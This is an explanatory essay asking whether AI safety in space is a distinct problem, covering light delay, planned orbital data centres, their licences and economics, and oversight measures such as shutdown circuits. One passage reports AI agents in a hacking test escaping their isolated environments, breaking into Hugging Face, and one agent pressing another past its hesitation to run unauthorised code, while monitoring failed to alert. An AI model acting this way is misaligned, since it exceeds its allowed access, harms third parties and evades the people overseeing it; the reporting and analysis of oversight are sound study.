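# Is AI safety in space a distinct problem, or AI governance under harder physical constraints?

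## What is the dispute, and what would make AI in space a distinct problem?

AI in space is artificial intelligence that runs on or directly commands hardware beyond the atmosphere. Examples include a satellite that steers itself around debris and a rover that chooses which rocks to examine. The term also covers the orbital data centres that several companies now plan, which are satellites with AI chips that would do computing for customers on the ground. Space agencies and companies want these systems because spacecraft are hard to reach and communication with them is slow. For the same reasons, some writers think AI in space is a distinct safety problem, and the boldest of them think humanity's future is at stake. Others think it raises the familiar problems of AI governance in a place where everything costs more and takes longer.

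Communication gets harder and slower with distance. Low Earth orbit, where most satellites fly, extends to about 2,000 km above the ground, and a radio signal covers that height in less than a hundredth of a second. Cislunar space is the region between Earth and the Moon, including orbits around the Moon. A signal from the Moon takes about 1.3 seconds to reach Earth. Everything beyond the Moon is deep space, where *Integrating Human-In-The-Loop AI to Tackle Space Communication Delay Challenges* (Mavrakis, Law and Shum) puts the communication delay for crews at several minutes to nearly an hour. A signal to the nearest star would take more than four years. Engineers call this travel time the light delay, and better radios cannot shorten it.

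### The argument that the risk is existential

*AI policy for space* (March 2026) makes the strongest claim, concluding that "the risks of algorithmic miscalculation in a vacuum are existential". It is an unsigned policy brief of about a page on the personal website of Soumya Banerjee, a senior lecturer in computer science at the University of York. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, and the brief contains no separate argument that miscalculation in space poses one.

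The brief does list dangers that could support an argument, though. In cislunar space, its author writes, light delay keeps people from intervening in real time. Two opposing AI systems that misread each other's intentions could start a local conflict before anyone on Earth knew of the first move. They could also start a debris cascade, or Kessler syndrome, in which fragments from one collision cause further collisions. In deep space, the author worries about loss of control, where people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The author cites a warning from the International AI Safety Report 2026 about models that plan far ahead and resist shutdown, and adds that nobody can go and unplug a malfunctioning machine in space.

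Put in order, the reasoning seems to run like this:

1. Nobody can reach the hardware.
2. Signals arrive too late for people to step in.
3. The damage is permanent.
4. Therefore the risk is existential.

The conclusion does not follow without a further premise, that the harm extends to humanity as a whole, and the brief does not supply it. If a mining robot on an asteroid misjudged the rock and wrecked itself, nobody could reach it, the command to stop would arrive twenty minutes late, and the loss would be permanent. All three premises would be true, but only one robot would be lost. A clash between spacecraft would hurt their owners and perhaps their owners' governments. A debris cascade would hurt most people, because most people rely on satellites, but that harm would still be far less severe than extinction.

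A second difficulty is that the premises must all be true of the same system at the same time. Access is worst and signal delay is longest in deep space, where there is least to destroy. Nearly all satellites and people are on or close to Earth, where signals arrive quickly. The brief combines lasting damage from spacecraft collisions nearer Earth with a machine in deep space that nobody can unplug. Defending the conclusion requires describing a single system, in one place, that satisfies every premise.

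Some candidates for the missing premise appear in *Safely advancing a spacefaring humanity with artificial intelligence*, a 2023 paper by Richards, Cernev and colleagues. They point out that the systems governments use to command their nuclear forces are largely in space. They argue that as new weapons shorten the time for decisions, militaries will have more reason to let software decide, and a misperception could then escalate into war. They also imagine an autonomous asteroid defence that misjudges a threat or botches the deflection, causing an impact that kills large numbers of people. A third candidate is the general worry that an advanced AI system might gain enough power that people never regain control.

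These cases would extend the argument, but they change its subject. In the nuclear case, the scale of the harm comes from warheads on Earth. In the takeover case, it comes from what the AI system can do, and the same system would also be dangerous on Earth. Space contributes a trigger, or a place where the machine is harder to reach. The asteroid case suits the brief better because the object that would kill people is in space. But Richards and colleagues describe fully autonomous asteroid defence only as something that people may eventually build.

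### Milder claims, and the reply to them

Richards and colleagues write of "catastrophic" consequences for life on Earth, space stations and settlements, but they don't use the word "existential", although three of the five worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They argue that AI in space both aggravates old threats and creates new risks. Most of their examples are of old threats made worse. Maintenance software designed to cut costs and allow more flights might disregard wear on a vehicle and cause the deaths of space tourists, much as eroded safety margins killed the crew of the shuttle Challenger. A radiation monitor might fail to communicate with the shield it controls, exposing everyone on a station. Their "dual governance gap" likewise combines two known gaps, because AI and space exploration are both advancing faster than the laws that govern them.

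The Brookings commentary *AI drives new opportunities and risks in space* (January 2026) goes further, claiming that AI and space technology together create "entirely new categories of risk" that traditional governance cannot handle. It calls this a double dual-use problem, because both technologies have civilian and military uses. The commentary does not list the new categories, but it argues that decisions in space take microseconds, so rules that assume a human in the loop (a person who must approve an action before the system takes it) do not apply. But fast decisions are not unique to space. Brookings itself draws a comparison with nuclear power plants, where automatic safety systems act without waiting for approval. Engineers and regulators have worked with such systems on the ground for decades, so the need to act faster than a person can approve is hardly a new category of risk.

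Two months later, *AI policy for space* uses the same phrase and supports it with a more concrete case. An AI system that mines asteroids has to manoeuvre, identify a target and drill. An AI system for sabotage in orbit needs much the same abilities, so an adversary's software might be unable to distinguish a mining drone from an interceptor. The argument has some merit, but any craft that can approach and grip another can repair it or damage it, whether or not AI is at the controls. AI seems to make it harder for outsiders, and perhaps the operators too, to know why the craft is moving as it is.

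Another argument that AI in space is a distinct problem concerns jurisdiction. Leicht, in *escape velocity*, notes that when people discuss how to stop a runaway AI, they talk about sending troops into data centres, pouring water on the chips or shutting the power stations. JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) argues that orbital AI systems "cannot be easily shut down, sanctioned, or inspected", and that companies that launch them gain a kind of permanent offshore status. That overstates the legal problem, because the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. But it does identify a worry unrelated to extinction, which is that a government may have full legal authority to give an order but no practical way to enforce it.

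The opposing view is that licensing, liability, audits and shutdown requirements apply to AI in space as they do on the ground. On this view, distance makes them harder and more expensive to carry out, and regulators should adapt them rather than found a new field.

Almudena Azcárate Ortega, who leads work on space law at the Secure World Foundation, comes close to this position in the interview *AI in Outer Space* (Bharadwaj and Azcárate Ortega, 2026). She says the principles of the Outer Space Treaty still hold in the age of AI: "We are not starting from scratch." She also doubts that combat in space would be split-second, because spacecraft move predictably and in general slowly, and a manoeuvre can take days, depending on the orbit. If she is right, a delay of a second or two will rarely matter between Earth and the Moon, and the premise about late signals is much weaker there. She still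 sees dangers. Someone could feed false data to the AI system that manages a satellite and make the satellite hit another one, although she knows of no documented case. AI also makes operations more opaque, when rival states already find them hard to interpret.

The two camps recommend similar measures. In *Ensuring Responsible AI in Space and Earth Observation* (2025), the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) asks for safety cases before deployment (documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use), incident reports, adversarial testing and dependable fail-safes. It also suggests a human in the loop where signals are quick and a human on the loop in deep space, and the March brief adopts nearly the same rule. Richards and colleagues, who believe AI in space poses new risks, call for design standards, decision logs, penetration testing, kill switches and an extension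 of NASA's existing framework for the ethical use of AI. Almost all of these measures would be familiar to someone who regulates AI in hospitals, so part of the dispute must be about what "distinct" means.

### Three tests

"Distinct" can mean at least three things: that space creates a way for harm to arise that has no real counterpart on the ground, that the harm reaches a new scale, or that policymakers need rules or tools they would not create for the same AI system on Earth.

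A problem can be distinct in one of these senses and ordinary in the others. Radiation in orbit can corrupt a computer's memory and so change what an AI system does. This mechanism is arguably distinct, because radiation is much less of a concern on the ground. But the result may be the loss of one satellite, and the remedy is to test the electronics before launch, as engineers have long done. The false-data attack that Azcárate Ortega describes uses a familiar mechanism, since hackers often mislead software on Earth. In orbit, however, it could do damage on a new scale, because the resulting collision could scatter fragments among satellites whose owners were not involved.

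Suppose a company runs an ordinary language model in orbit, with ordinary faults, for customers who would be no worse off if it failed there than in Texas. Neither the mechanism nor the scale of the harm is new. A regulator who wants to know which chips the company is using, and for what, could send an inspector to a data center in Texas. For a satellite, the regulator has to find this out before launch or rely on monitoring equipment that the builders put inside, so the rule has to be different even though the harm is the same.

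By these tests, the March brief makes a claim about scale, Brookings makes one about mechanism with its new categories, and JURIST mostly addresses instruments. Someone could reject the existential claim entirely and still agree that governments are unable to inspect sites they can't visit.

### The law of the horse

Lawyers had a similar dispute about the internet in the 1990s, and it shows why the question of instruments deserves the most attention. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, Easterbrook (1996), a federal appeals judge, told a conference of internet lawyers that they did not really have a subject. His title came from a former dean who was proud that his law school offered no course on the law of the horse. Many cases involve horse sales, races, veterinary care or kicks, but a student who reads every case about kicks will not learn the law of torts (civil wrongs) very well.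 Even a future horse trader would do better to study torts, property and commercial transactions in general. Easterbrook advised developing sound general law on intellectual property and then applying it to computer networks. He added that lawyers' predictions about new technology are very likely to be false, so rules tailored to one technology are unlikely to work well.

Computers, he said, had made copying cheaper and so made breaking copyright more tempting. That might justify more resources for prosecutors, he granted, "but movement along a cost continuum does not call for change in legal substance". The sceptical case about AI in space applies the same reasoning to distance. A satellite costs more to inspect and repair than a warehouse. On this view, regulators will therefore need bigger budgets and operators will need more insurance, but the law can stay as it is.

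This argument is good as long as the difference really is one of cost. But no budget will get an inspector to a probe near Jupiter by next month, or a technician there to shut it down. When a rule demands something that nobody can do at any price, more money for enforcement does not help. Easterbrook himself wanted property rights in domain names, where he thought none properly existed, and a shared protocol under which each computer file would carry its own terms for copying. So even on his view, a gap in the general law can justify a new instrument.

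Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, replied that a place can matter because law governs behaviour alongside social norms, markets and what he called architecture, the physical world as people find it. His example was a rule against selling pornography to children. In a shop, the rule works partly because the seller can see that a customer is a child. A website in 1999 had no easy way to tell a child from an adult, so the same rule stopped working. Lawmakers could either change the law to suit this new feature of the environment or try to change the feature so that the law worked again.

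Rules for AI depend on architecture in the same way. An audit requires that the auditor can get in, and a shutdown order requires that somebody on the site, or the police, can carry it out. Moving the hardware into orbit removes these physical conditions without changing the text of the rules. This is presumably one reason why Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), though sceptical of the economics, still treats a large move of computing into orbit as a fairly big deal for AI governance.

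The analogy fails in one respect. Lessig could insist that cyberspace has no nature, because programmers wrote its code and could rewrite it, but space does have one. Lawmakers can't shorten the light delay or bring an asteroid within reach of a repair crew. They can, however, require changes to the machine, such as a shutdown circuit that ground controllers can trigger, a safe mode (a minimal state to which a spacecraft reverts after a fault while it waits for instructions), or sensors that report how the operator is using the chips. Both of Lessig's options therefore remain available, but lawmakers can count on the second only until launch. After that, they depend on what the builders put on board and what a radio link can still alter.

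In the published introduction to *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig wrote that his claim was specific to cyberspace and that he was not defending the law of the horse. He did not claim that every specialised area of life teaches something about law. Anyone who makes the same claim about space therefore has to name the feature that makes the ordinary rule fail. A difference in degree can be enough. Lessig conceded that one of his own features, the ease with which a government can hide its regulation inside software, differed from the offline world only in degree, but he still thought it raised a constitutional question. Much of the argument over whether AI in space is "really" new could continue without requiring anyone to redraft a rule.

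The three tests are therefore not equally useful for policy. A new mechanism with an old remedy creates work for engineers and insurers, but not for legislators. A new scale of harm affects priority, meaning how much money to spend, how strictly to enforce rules, and what probability of harm to tolerate. If the existential claim were true, AI in space would belong near the top of every government's list, even if the rules stayed the same. Only the test of instruments shows a government what rules to write, and people can apply it without first agreeing about extinction. They can take an existing rule, find the physical fact it depends on, and check whether that fact still holds 500 km up, at the Moon, and at Mars.

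## What AI is in space now, and what is planned?

Most AI in space today is narrow software that steers a spacecraft or a robot. A few satellites have also run general-purpose language models as experiments. Orbital data centres, which would hold far more computing power than anything now in orbit, exist only as plans and licence applications. An argument that works for one of these may fail for the others, so checking a rule against the physical facts requires knowing which machines it would govern.

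### Software that steers spacecraft

Drivers on Earth choose destinations for Perseverance, the NASA rover that landed on Mars in 2021, but the rover finds much of its own way to them. Its onboard software builds a three-dimensional map from stereo images of the ground ahead, compares possible paths and picks one that avoids rocks and steep slopes. If it finds none, the rover stops and waits for instructions. On the International Space Station, Stanford researchers have used machine learning to plan routes for Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that flies around the cabin. The learned model generates an initial route and a conventional planner corrects it, so a poor initial route should waste time but not cause a collision.

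Starlink, SpaceX's constellation of internet satellites, acts on its own far more often. It had around 9,400 working satellites in February, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026). The satellites receive predictions of close approaches, and onboard software estimates the probability of a collision. If the probability exceeds a threshold SpaceX's engineers set beforehand, the satellite fires its thruster. According to Forethought, the satellites make more than 300,000 avoidance manoeuvres a year, or 35 to 40 each. Across the fleet that is about one every hundred seconds, which a well-staffed control room could perhaps match. If a million satellites manoeuvred equally often, there would be more than one every second.

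Starlink also complicates UNOOSA's suggestion to keep a human in the loop where signal delays are short. Most Starlink satellites fly about 500 km up, but they already manoeuvre without anyone's approval. People are at most on the loop, meaning they supervise a system that acts by itself, and they can override it. SpaceX presumably automated the job because there are so many satellites, so distance is only one reason to take people out of the loop, and not the main one in low Earth orbit.

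Engineers decide in advance which actions Perseverance, Astrobee and Starlink can take without human approval. This range of actions, or action envelope, is narrow for all three. A Starlink satellite could still dodge at the wrong moment or, as Azcárate Ortega fears, act on false data. But it cannot plan to keep itself running, so warnings about models that resist shutdown have little relevance to it.

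### Language models on satellites

Starcloud, a company in Redmond, Washington, whose investors include the chipmaker Nvidia, has one satellite in orbit. Starcloud-1 launched in November 2025 with an Nvidia H100, an AI chip used in data centres on the ground, according to Advanced Television's *Starcloud wants 88,000 satellites* (2026). The 60 kg satellite tested a version of Google's Gemini, according to Geekweek's *Jeszcze więcej "śmieci". Chcą wysłać w kosmos 88 tys. satelitów AI*. Google does not publish Gemini's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so the model was probably Gemma, a smaller relative that anyone can download. Forethought reports that China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites and has run Alibaba's language model Qwen3.

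These experiments are tiny. For comparison, Forethought cites a single Meta cluster on the ground with 16,384 H100s. But the experiments do show that a commercial AI chip can survive launch and run a language model in orbit, at least for a while.

A language model can run on a satellite without commanding it. The model on Starcloud-1 was a payload, like a camera, and the reports describe a computing demonstration, with no sign that the model steered anything. Giving a general-purpose model control of a spacecraft would be a larger step. The model's action envelope could then include any command it can write, unless engineers put a separate check between the model and the thrusters.

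### The plans and their licences

In November 2025, Google announced Project Suncatcher, which it still calls a moonshot. The satellites would carry TPUs, Google's own AI chips, in a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit, which follows the line between day and night and gives their solar panels almost constant sunlight. Neighbouring satellites would fly within about a kilometre of each other so that optical links between them could carry one to two terabits per second. According to Google's *We’re partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch*, the first large launch should take place in early 2029, and each satellite will have roughly the capacity of one data-centre rack.

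Four other American companies have asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' radio links, to let them launch much larger fleets.

| Applicant | Satellites | Altitude | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (Starmind) | up to 1,000,000 | 500–1,002 km | approved on 25 November, with conditions |
| Orbital | up to 100,000 | 500–850 km | filed on 24 June, apparently still pending |
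| Starcloud | 88,000 | 600–850 km | accepted for review on 13 March, apparently still pending |
| Blue Origin (Project Sunrise) | more than 50,000 | not given | still pending on 25 November |

The Russian-language report *Проект «Восход солнца»* (2026) attributes the figure for Blue Origin to the company's founder, Jeff Bezos. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026) confirms that Blue Origin was still waiting for approval when SpaceX received it. Bloomberg adds that the FCC had never before authorised orbital data centres, so Starcloud and Orbital can't have had approval by then either.

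An application is weak evidence that a company can build what it describes. Orbital was about five months old and had raised $5 million when it filed, according to Mediasat's *Стартап Orbital подав заявку на розгортання 100 000 орбітальних дата-центрів* (2026). It proposes a fleet of 100,000 satellites, each weighing 1.5 to 2.5 tonnes, with 10 gigawatts of computing power in total. At 150 tonnes per launch, the fleet would need between 1,000 and 1,700 flights of the largest rocket now under development.

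SpaceX's application is more credible because SpaceX builds that rocket. The company filed on 30 January, and the FCC (2026) then invited public comment on what SpaceX called the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", one that uses all of its star's energy. Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society all asked the FCC to refuse, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). The full fleet of a million satellites would be about 60 times the roughly 17,000 now operating in orbit. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* describes satellites 70 to 75 m across that generate up to 250 kilowatts each, so a million would generate up to 250 gigawatts. By comparison, Forethought cites forecasts that perhaps 100 gigawatts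 of data centres will be built on Earth by 2030.

The approval covers only backup radio links and emergency tracking and command, as TechRadar's *'This will be a great asset to America and the world'* explains, and SpaceX must submit more documents on debris before it uses some of the higher orbits. The deadlines are loose. SpaceX doesn't have to operate its first satellite until November 2033, so it could keep its licence for almost seven years with nothing in orbit. It must then operate a tenth of the fleet by 2035, half by 2038 and all of it by November 2040. The company expects to start as early as 2028, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*.

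### The economics

Whether anyone builds these fleets depends mostly on the price of launch. According to a detailed cost model that Forethought published in May 2026, a solar panel in a dawn-dusk orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. Forethought's case for orbit starts with this extra energy, which is worth having only if launching the panel is cheap.

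Forethought estimates that producing one kilowatt of continuous power in orbit, with a solar array like those on Starlink satellites, takes $1,198 of hardware weighing 17.56 kg. At a launch price of *p* dollars per kilogram, that kilowatt costs 1,198 + 17.56*p* dollars. The cheapest off-grid alternative in Forethought's comparison, solar panels with batteries and a gas turbine for bad weather, costs $5,590 per kilowatt. The two cost the same when *p* is about $250. At today's launch price of about $1,500 per kilogram, the kilowatt in orbit would cost about $27,500, nearly five times as much as the off-grid alternative.

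The launch price at which orbit becomes cheaper depends on the power source used on the ground. A solar plant without a gas turbine needs batteries for several days of cloud, which raises the cost on the ground to $20,307 per kilowatt. Orbit would then be cheaper at a launch price of about $1,090 per kilogram, not far below the present price. Forethought estimates that launch at $50 per kilogram would bring the cost of solar power in orbit down to between $25 and $45 per megawatt-hour, cheaper than any source on Earth today.

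Cheap power does not guarantee a cheap data centre. Forethought also compares the total cost of one gigawatt of computing over five years:

| Data centre | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Earth, on the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Earth, off-grid solar with gas backup | $36.8 billion |
| Earth, off-grid with full battery backup | $42.5 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion |
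| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion |

Computing hardware accounts for $25.6 billion in every row. At a launch price of $250 per kilogram, where electricity breaks even, the orbital data centre still costs over $10 billion more than one on the grid. Its owner has to launch servers and radiators as well as solar panels, and buy spare capacity because nobody can replace a failed chip. The whole data centre breaks even near $100 per kilogram. But the estimates for $100 and $50 also assume equipment 17% and 54% lighter than its counterpart on the ground, so the savings don't come from cheaper launch alone.

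A launch price of $100 per kilogram requires SpaceX to reuse its heavy rocket, Starship, many times. Forethought assumes that a Starship costs $90 million to build and $5 million per flight to operate. If the booster and the upper stage each fly ten times, a flight costs $14 million, or about $93 per kilogram with 150 tonnes of cargo. If SpaceX reuses only the booster, the price stays near $228 per kilogram. In May, SpaceX had not yet caught an upper stage or flown one twice. The Los Angeles Times reported in November that mechanical arms at the launchpad had caught a returning Starship, a day after its booster exploded. The catch meets one of Forethought's outstanding milestones, but it is far short of the ten flights per vehicle that the $93 figure assumes.

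The early systems would probably run models that were trained on the ground. A satellite can answer a chatbot query on its own because the query needs only one copy of the model. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips to combine their results at every step, and today's commercial links between satellites, at 1 to 100 gigabits per second, are far too slow for this. Google hopes to solve the problem by flying its satellites close together. Starcloud plans to eventually attach computing modules to a single large station, which would require a kind of assembly nobody has yet tried in space.

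Radiation is another reason to run models in orbit before trying to train them there. It can flip bits in memory. An operator can reload a finished model from a clean copy, but an error during training might spread into the model itself. Forethought thinks error correction will probably deal with this. If limited bandwidth keeps training on the ground, governments will still be able to visit the sites where companies train frontier models, even if many copies run in orbit.

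Forethought expects orbital data centres to provide no meaningful share of computing before 2030, assuming AI has not transformed the economy by then. In its slow scenario, about 1,100 launches in 2031 carry about 4 gigawatts of computing into orbit. Even the slow scenario would require a change in regulation, because US launch-site approvals currently cap Starship at 145 flights a year, enough for about half a gigawatt. In the fast scenario, up to 100 gigawatts are running in orbit by the end of 2030. Forethought doesn't expect the fast scenario, but it finds it credible that much or most of the new computing built during the 2030s could go into orbit.

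### Doubts about feasibility

In the Brookings commentary *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*, Tokos (2026) questions whether such data centres can work at all. Her main objection is heat. Data centres on Earth pass their heat to the surrounding air, but a satellite in a vacuum has to radiate it away. Tokos cites a calculation that a single orbital data centre would need 2.15 million square feet of radiators. She also mentions maintenance, weight, cost and ultraviolet damage to radiators, and notes that investors have valued SpaceX enormously without clear technical proof.

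The radiator would cover about 200,000 square metres. Forethought calculates that a two-sided panel at 20°C sheds 633 watts per square metre, so that area would cool a data centre of about 126 megawatts. Forethought's estimates put the radiator's weight at about 720 tonnes, or five Starship flights. Launching it would cost $180 million at $250 per kilogram, compared with about $3.2 billion for the computing hardware it cools. At today's launch price, it would cost over $1 billion. Cooling is therefore mainly another cost that depends on launch prices, rather than a physical barrier.

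This calculation relies on lightweight radiators that nobody has flown at such a scale. Forethought assumes panels that shed about 175 watts per kilogram, while those on the International Space Station shed about 13. It estimates that using the station's design would add over $8 billion per gigawatt, with launch at $250 per kilogram. That looks too low, because at 13 watts per kilogram a gigawatt needs about 77,000 tonnes of radiators, which would cost about $19 billion to launch. So Tokos has good reason to call the technology unproven, even if the radiator area she cites doesn't rule it out.

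The published details of Starmind also leave unclear how its satellites would stay cool. New Atlas reports that each satellite would have 110 square metres of double-sided radiators and up to 250 kilowatts of peak power. By Forethought's formula, radiators of that size at 40°C would shed about 95 kilowatts. To shed all 250, they would have to run at well over 100°C, and modern chips slow down at around 85°C. The chips may draw much less than peak power, the 110 square metres may count only part of the radiators, or the satellite may pump heat into hotter panels. The public figures don't show which of these explanations, if any, is right. Amazon had complained to the FCC that the proposal lacked technical detail.

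Google's own engineers are cautious as well. In a white paper on Suncatcher, summarised by Broadband Breakfast, they find the physics sound and the economics realistic by the mid-2030s, but list cooling, fast links to the ground and reliability in orbit as unsolved. Google would gain from enthusiasm for the project, so its caution deserves some weight. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, and researchers at Columbia University have also warned about obstacles to deployment, debris and the number of launches required, according to *Astronomers push back as SpaceX wins licence* (2026).

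Forethought's forecast of three to five years from May 2026 is therefore near the optimistic end, though Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, has predicted that orbit will be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. Forethought's forecast is probably weakest on reliability. It uses a chip failure rate from Meta's cluster on the ground, and Forethought acknowledges that the true rate in orbit could be much worse.

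### What the timing means for the dispute

The worries about false data and opaque manoeuvres already apply to Starlink, and rovers on Mars work under long signal delays. Regulators can study these systems now, and people who disagree about them can check how they have behaved.

The worry in JURIST that companies could gain a kind of permanent offshore status is mostly a forecast. A 60 kg satellite carrying one H100 is not a useful refuge from regulation, because its owner could do far more with a rented rack on the ground. The worry becomes serious only if launch gets cheap enough to put a large share of computing in orbit. Fears about loss of control depend on a further prediction that operators will give much more capable models command of spacecraft or run them where nobody can switch them off. Someone who expects launch to stay expensive could reasonably put both problems aside for a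 decade.

Governments have less freedom to wait, because they are already making decisions about the forecast systems. The FCC has approved Starmind, and the conditions that TechRadar and New Atlas describe cover radio, orbits, debris and deadlines, but not which AI models the satellites run or how anyone would stop one. If SpaceX keeps to its plan, the first satellites will fly in 2028, probably before anyone knows whether orbital computing is profitable. Regulators who want a shutdown circuit or a monitoring device on board would have to ask for it before launch.

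Forethought expects operators to replace orbital data centres about every five years, as SpaceX does with Starlink satellites, because the chips go out of date. A rule that came too late for the first satellites could therefore still apply to their replacements, and most of the fleet would comply within about five years.

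## How much does distance reduce human control?

Many of the proposed rules for AI in space assume that a person can step in before a machine does serious harm. If signals always arrived too late, as the March brief's argument requires, those rules would fail everywhere beyond the atmosphere. But the delay varies enormously. Radio signals travel at the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second, so the distance fixes the shortest possible delay:

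| Location | Distance from Earth | One-way light delay | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit | 550 km | 2 milliseconds | 4 milliseconds |
| Geostationary orbit | 35,800 km | 0.12 seconds | 0.24 seconds |
| Moon | 384,000 km | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars, at its closest | 56 million km | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Mars, at its farthest | 402 million km | 22 minutes | 45 minutes |
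| Nearest star | 4.2 light years | 4.2 years | over 8 years |

The distances to Mars come from NASA, which rounds the delays up to four and 24 minutes. The figure of 22 minutes, lower than NASA's 24, agrees with *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, in which McBrayer, Chai and Judd calculated the delay over the course of several possible missions.

### When a person can intervene

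Light delay is only part of the time a person needs. Somebody has to notice that something is wrong and then decide what to do. They may have to wait until an antenna can reach the spacecraft. The data also have to travel to Earth, and the command has to travel back. A person can therefore intervene only if

*duration of the event > detection time + decision time + waiting time for radio contact + round-trip light delay*

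The duration runs from the start of the event to the last moment a command would still help. In a collision, that moment comes well before impact, because a satellite needs time to move out of the way.

Suppose the operator of a satellite 550 km up gets 24 hours' warning of a conjunction, a close approach between two objects in orbit, and has to fire the thruster at least two hours before the closest approach. The round-trip light delay uses up a few thousandths of a second of the remaining 22 hours. The wait for contact can be much longer, because the satellite circles Earth about every 95 minutes and stays above any one ground station's horizon for at most about twelve minutes. An operator with a single station might wait hours, while one with many stations or relay satellites might wait a few minutes. The decision probably takes longest, but 22 hours is enough for engineers to refine the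 estimate of the risk, perhaps contact the other satellite's owner, and find a manoeuvre that does not cause another conjunction.

The example depends on early warning, which is often realistic because, as Azcárate Ortega points out, movements in orbit are mostly slow and predictable. Sudden events do occur, such as a thruster sticking open close to another satellite, but even then the few milliseconds of light delay would not be the reason people couldn't help.

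A lunar landing leaves much less time. If a lander spots a boulder from 100 m up while descending at 5 metres per second, it has 20 seconds to avoid it. Trimble (2017), in *Key Differences in Operating a Rover on the Moon vs. Mars*, estimates that the total delay in commanding a machine on the Moon can range from six seconds to more than forty, depending on data rates and communications overhead. Only 2.6 seconds of that is light delay. With a six-second delay, a quick controller might just move the lander sideways in time, but with a forty-second delay the lander would reach the ground before the command arrived. Communications overhead, which counts as waiting time in the condition above, is longer than the light delay even when the total is six seconds, and it makes up most of the delay when the total is forty.

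Engineers can reduce this overhead, but they cannot get below 2.6 seconds. A lander needs several thruster corrections every second to stay upright, so onboard software has to control the final descent however good the link is. A lunar rover is easier because it can stop. According to Trimble, people on Earth still could not drive one with a joystick, but they could command it in nearly real time. The Moon is also close enough for some of the rover's software to run on computers on Earth, while a Mars rover has to carry its flight software. If the lunar rover's AI ran on Earth, an operator could switch it off there, provided the rover was programmed to stay safe once the commands stopped.

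On an ordinary day, the longest delay in controlling a Mars rover is the wait for contact. JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates Perseverance, routinely sends the rover commands each Martian morning, and the rover returns nearly all its scientific data through spacecraft that pass overhead. If Perseverance stops in front of a difficult patch of rocks, its drivers may not get it moving again until the next morning. Light delay contributes little to that wait, because even the longest round trip for a signal takes 45 minutes, or 3% of a Martian day of about 24 hours and 40 minutes.

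If the rover starts to slide down a slope, however, only the light delay matters. Controllers can add antennas or work through the night, but the fastest possible response still takes six minutes. The European Space Agency's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time* explains that controllers distinguish between when an event happens and when they hear of it. In its example, the gap at Mars was over 13 minutes, so a command sent as soon as the news arrived would have reached Mars more than 26 minutes after the event. Real-time override from Earth is therefore impossible at Mars at any budget.

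### Near Earth, people are slower than the signal

Writers on military space sometimes attribute delays to distance when human procedures cause them. *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027*, published in The Space Review, describes a hypothetical early-warning satellite in geosynchronous orbit with only seconds to escape an approaching threat, and attributes the problem to a "massive light-time delay". A signal makes the round trip in a quarter of a second. In the same scenario, an officer has to see the threat on a screen, analyse its path and obtain approval through the chain of command. Those steps use up the available time, as they would if the threat were a missile approaching a ship. *AI policy for space* makes a similar mistake by defining "human decision-making latency" as the time a signal takes to travel from Earth and back, which excludes the time people take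 to decide.

The Space Review article's argument about jamming is better. If an adversary blocks the radio link, there is no upper limit on how long operators may wait to regain contact, even with a satellite a few hundred kilometres up. The onboard software then has to operate without human input until the link returns. Drones and ships on Earth have the same problem, but their commanders may be able to send someone to check on them.

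An attack in July 2026 shows how long people can take to react when everything happens on Earth. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, in test environments meant to isolate them from the internet. They escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

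According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July and concluded on 20 July, about nine days after the attack began, that its agents were probably behind it. If the agents had been running on Mars, even the longest round-trip signal delay would have added less than half a percent to those nine days.

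Detection took up most of the nine days. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. Detecting unusual activity also didn't ensure that anyone stopped it. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a security tool had flagged unusual network activity. OpenAI's staff traced it to the same kind of test, and the people on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. Hugging Face itself ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

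Light delay still matters because some steps of the attack took minutes, although the whole attack lasted for days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A person watching from the next room could have stopped that step, but a person on Earth watching agents on Mars could not, because even the shortest round trip for a signal takes slightly more than six minutes.

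OpenAI concluded that it needs safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". In practice, that means software that monitors other software and can stop it without waiting for a person. A data centre in Texas needs such a monitor for the same reason as one in orbit, so signal delay does little to distinguish AI in low Earth orbit from AI on the ground. Delay matters much more in deep space, where even a person who is watching at the right moment and knows what to do will be too late to stop a fast event.

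### How missions cope with the delay

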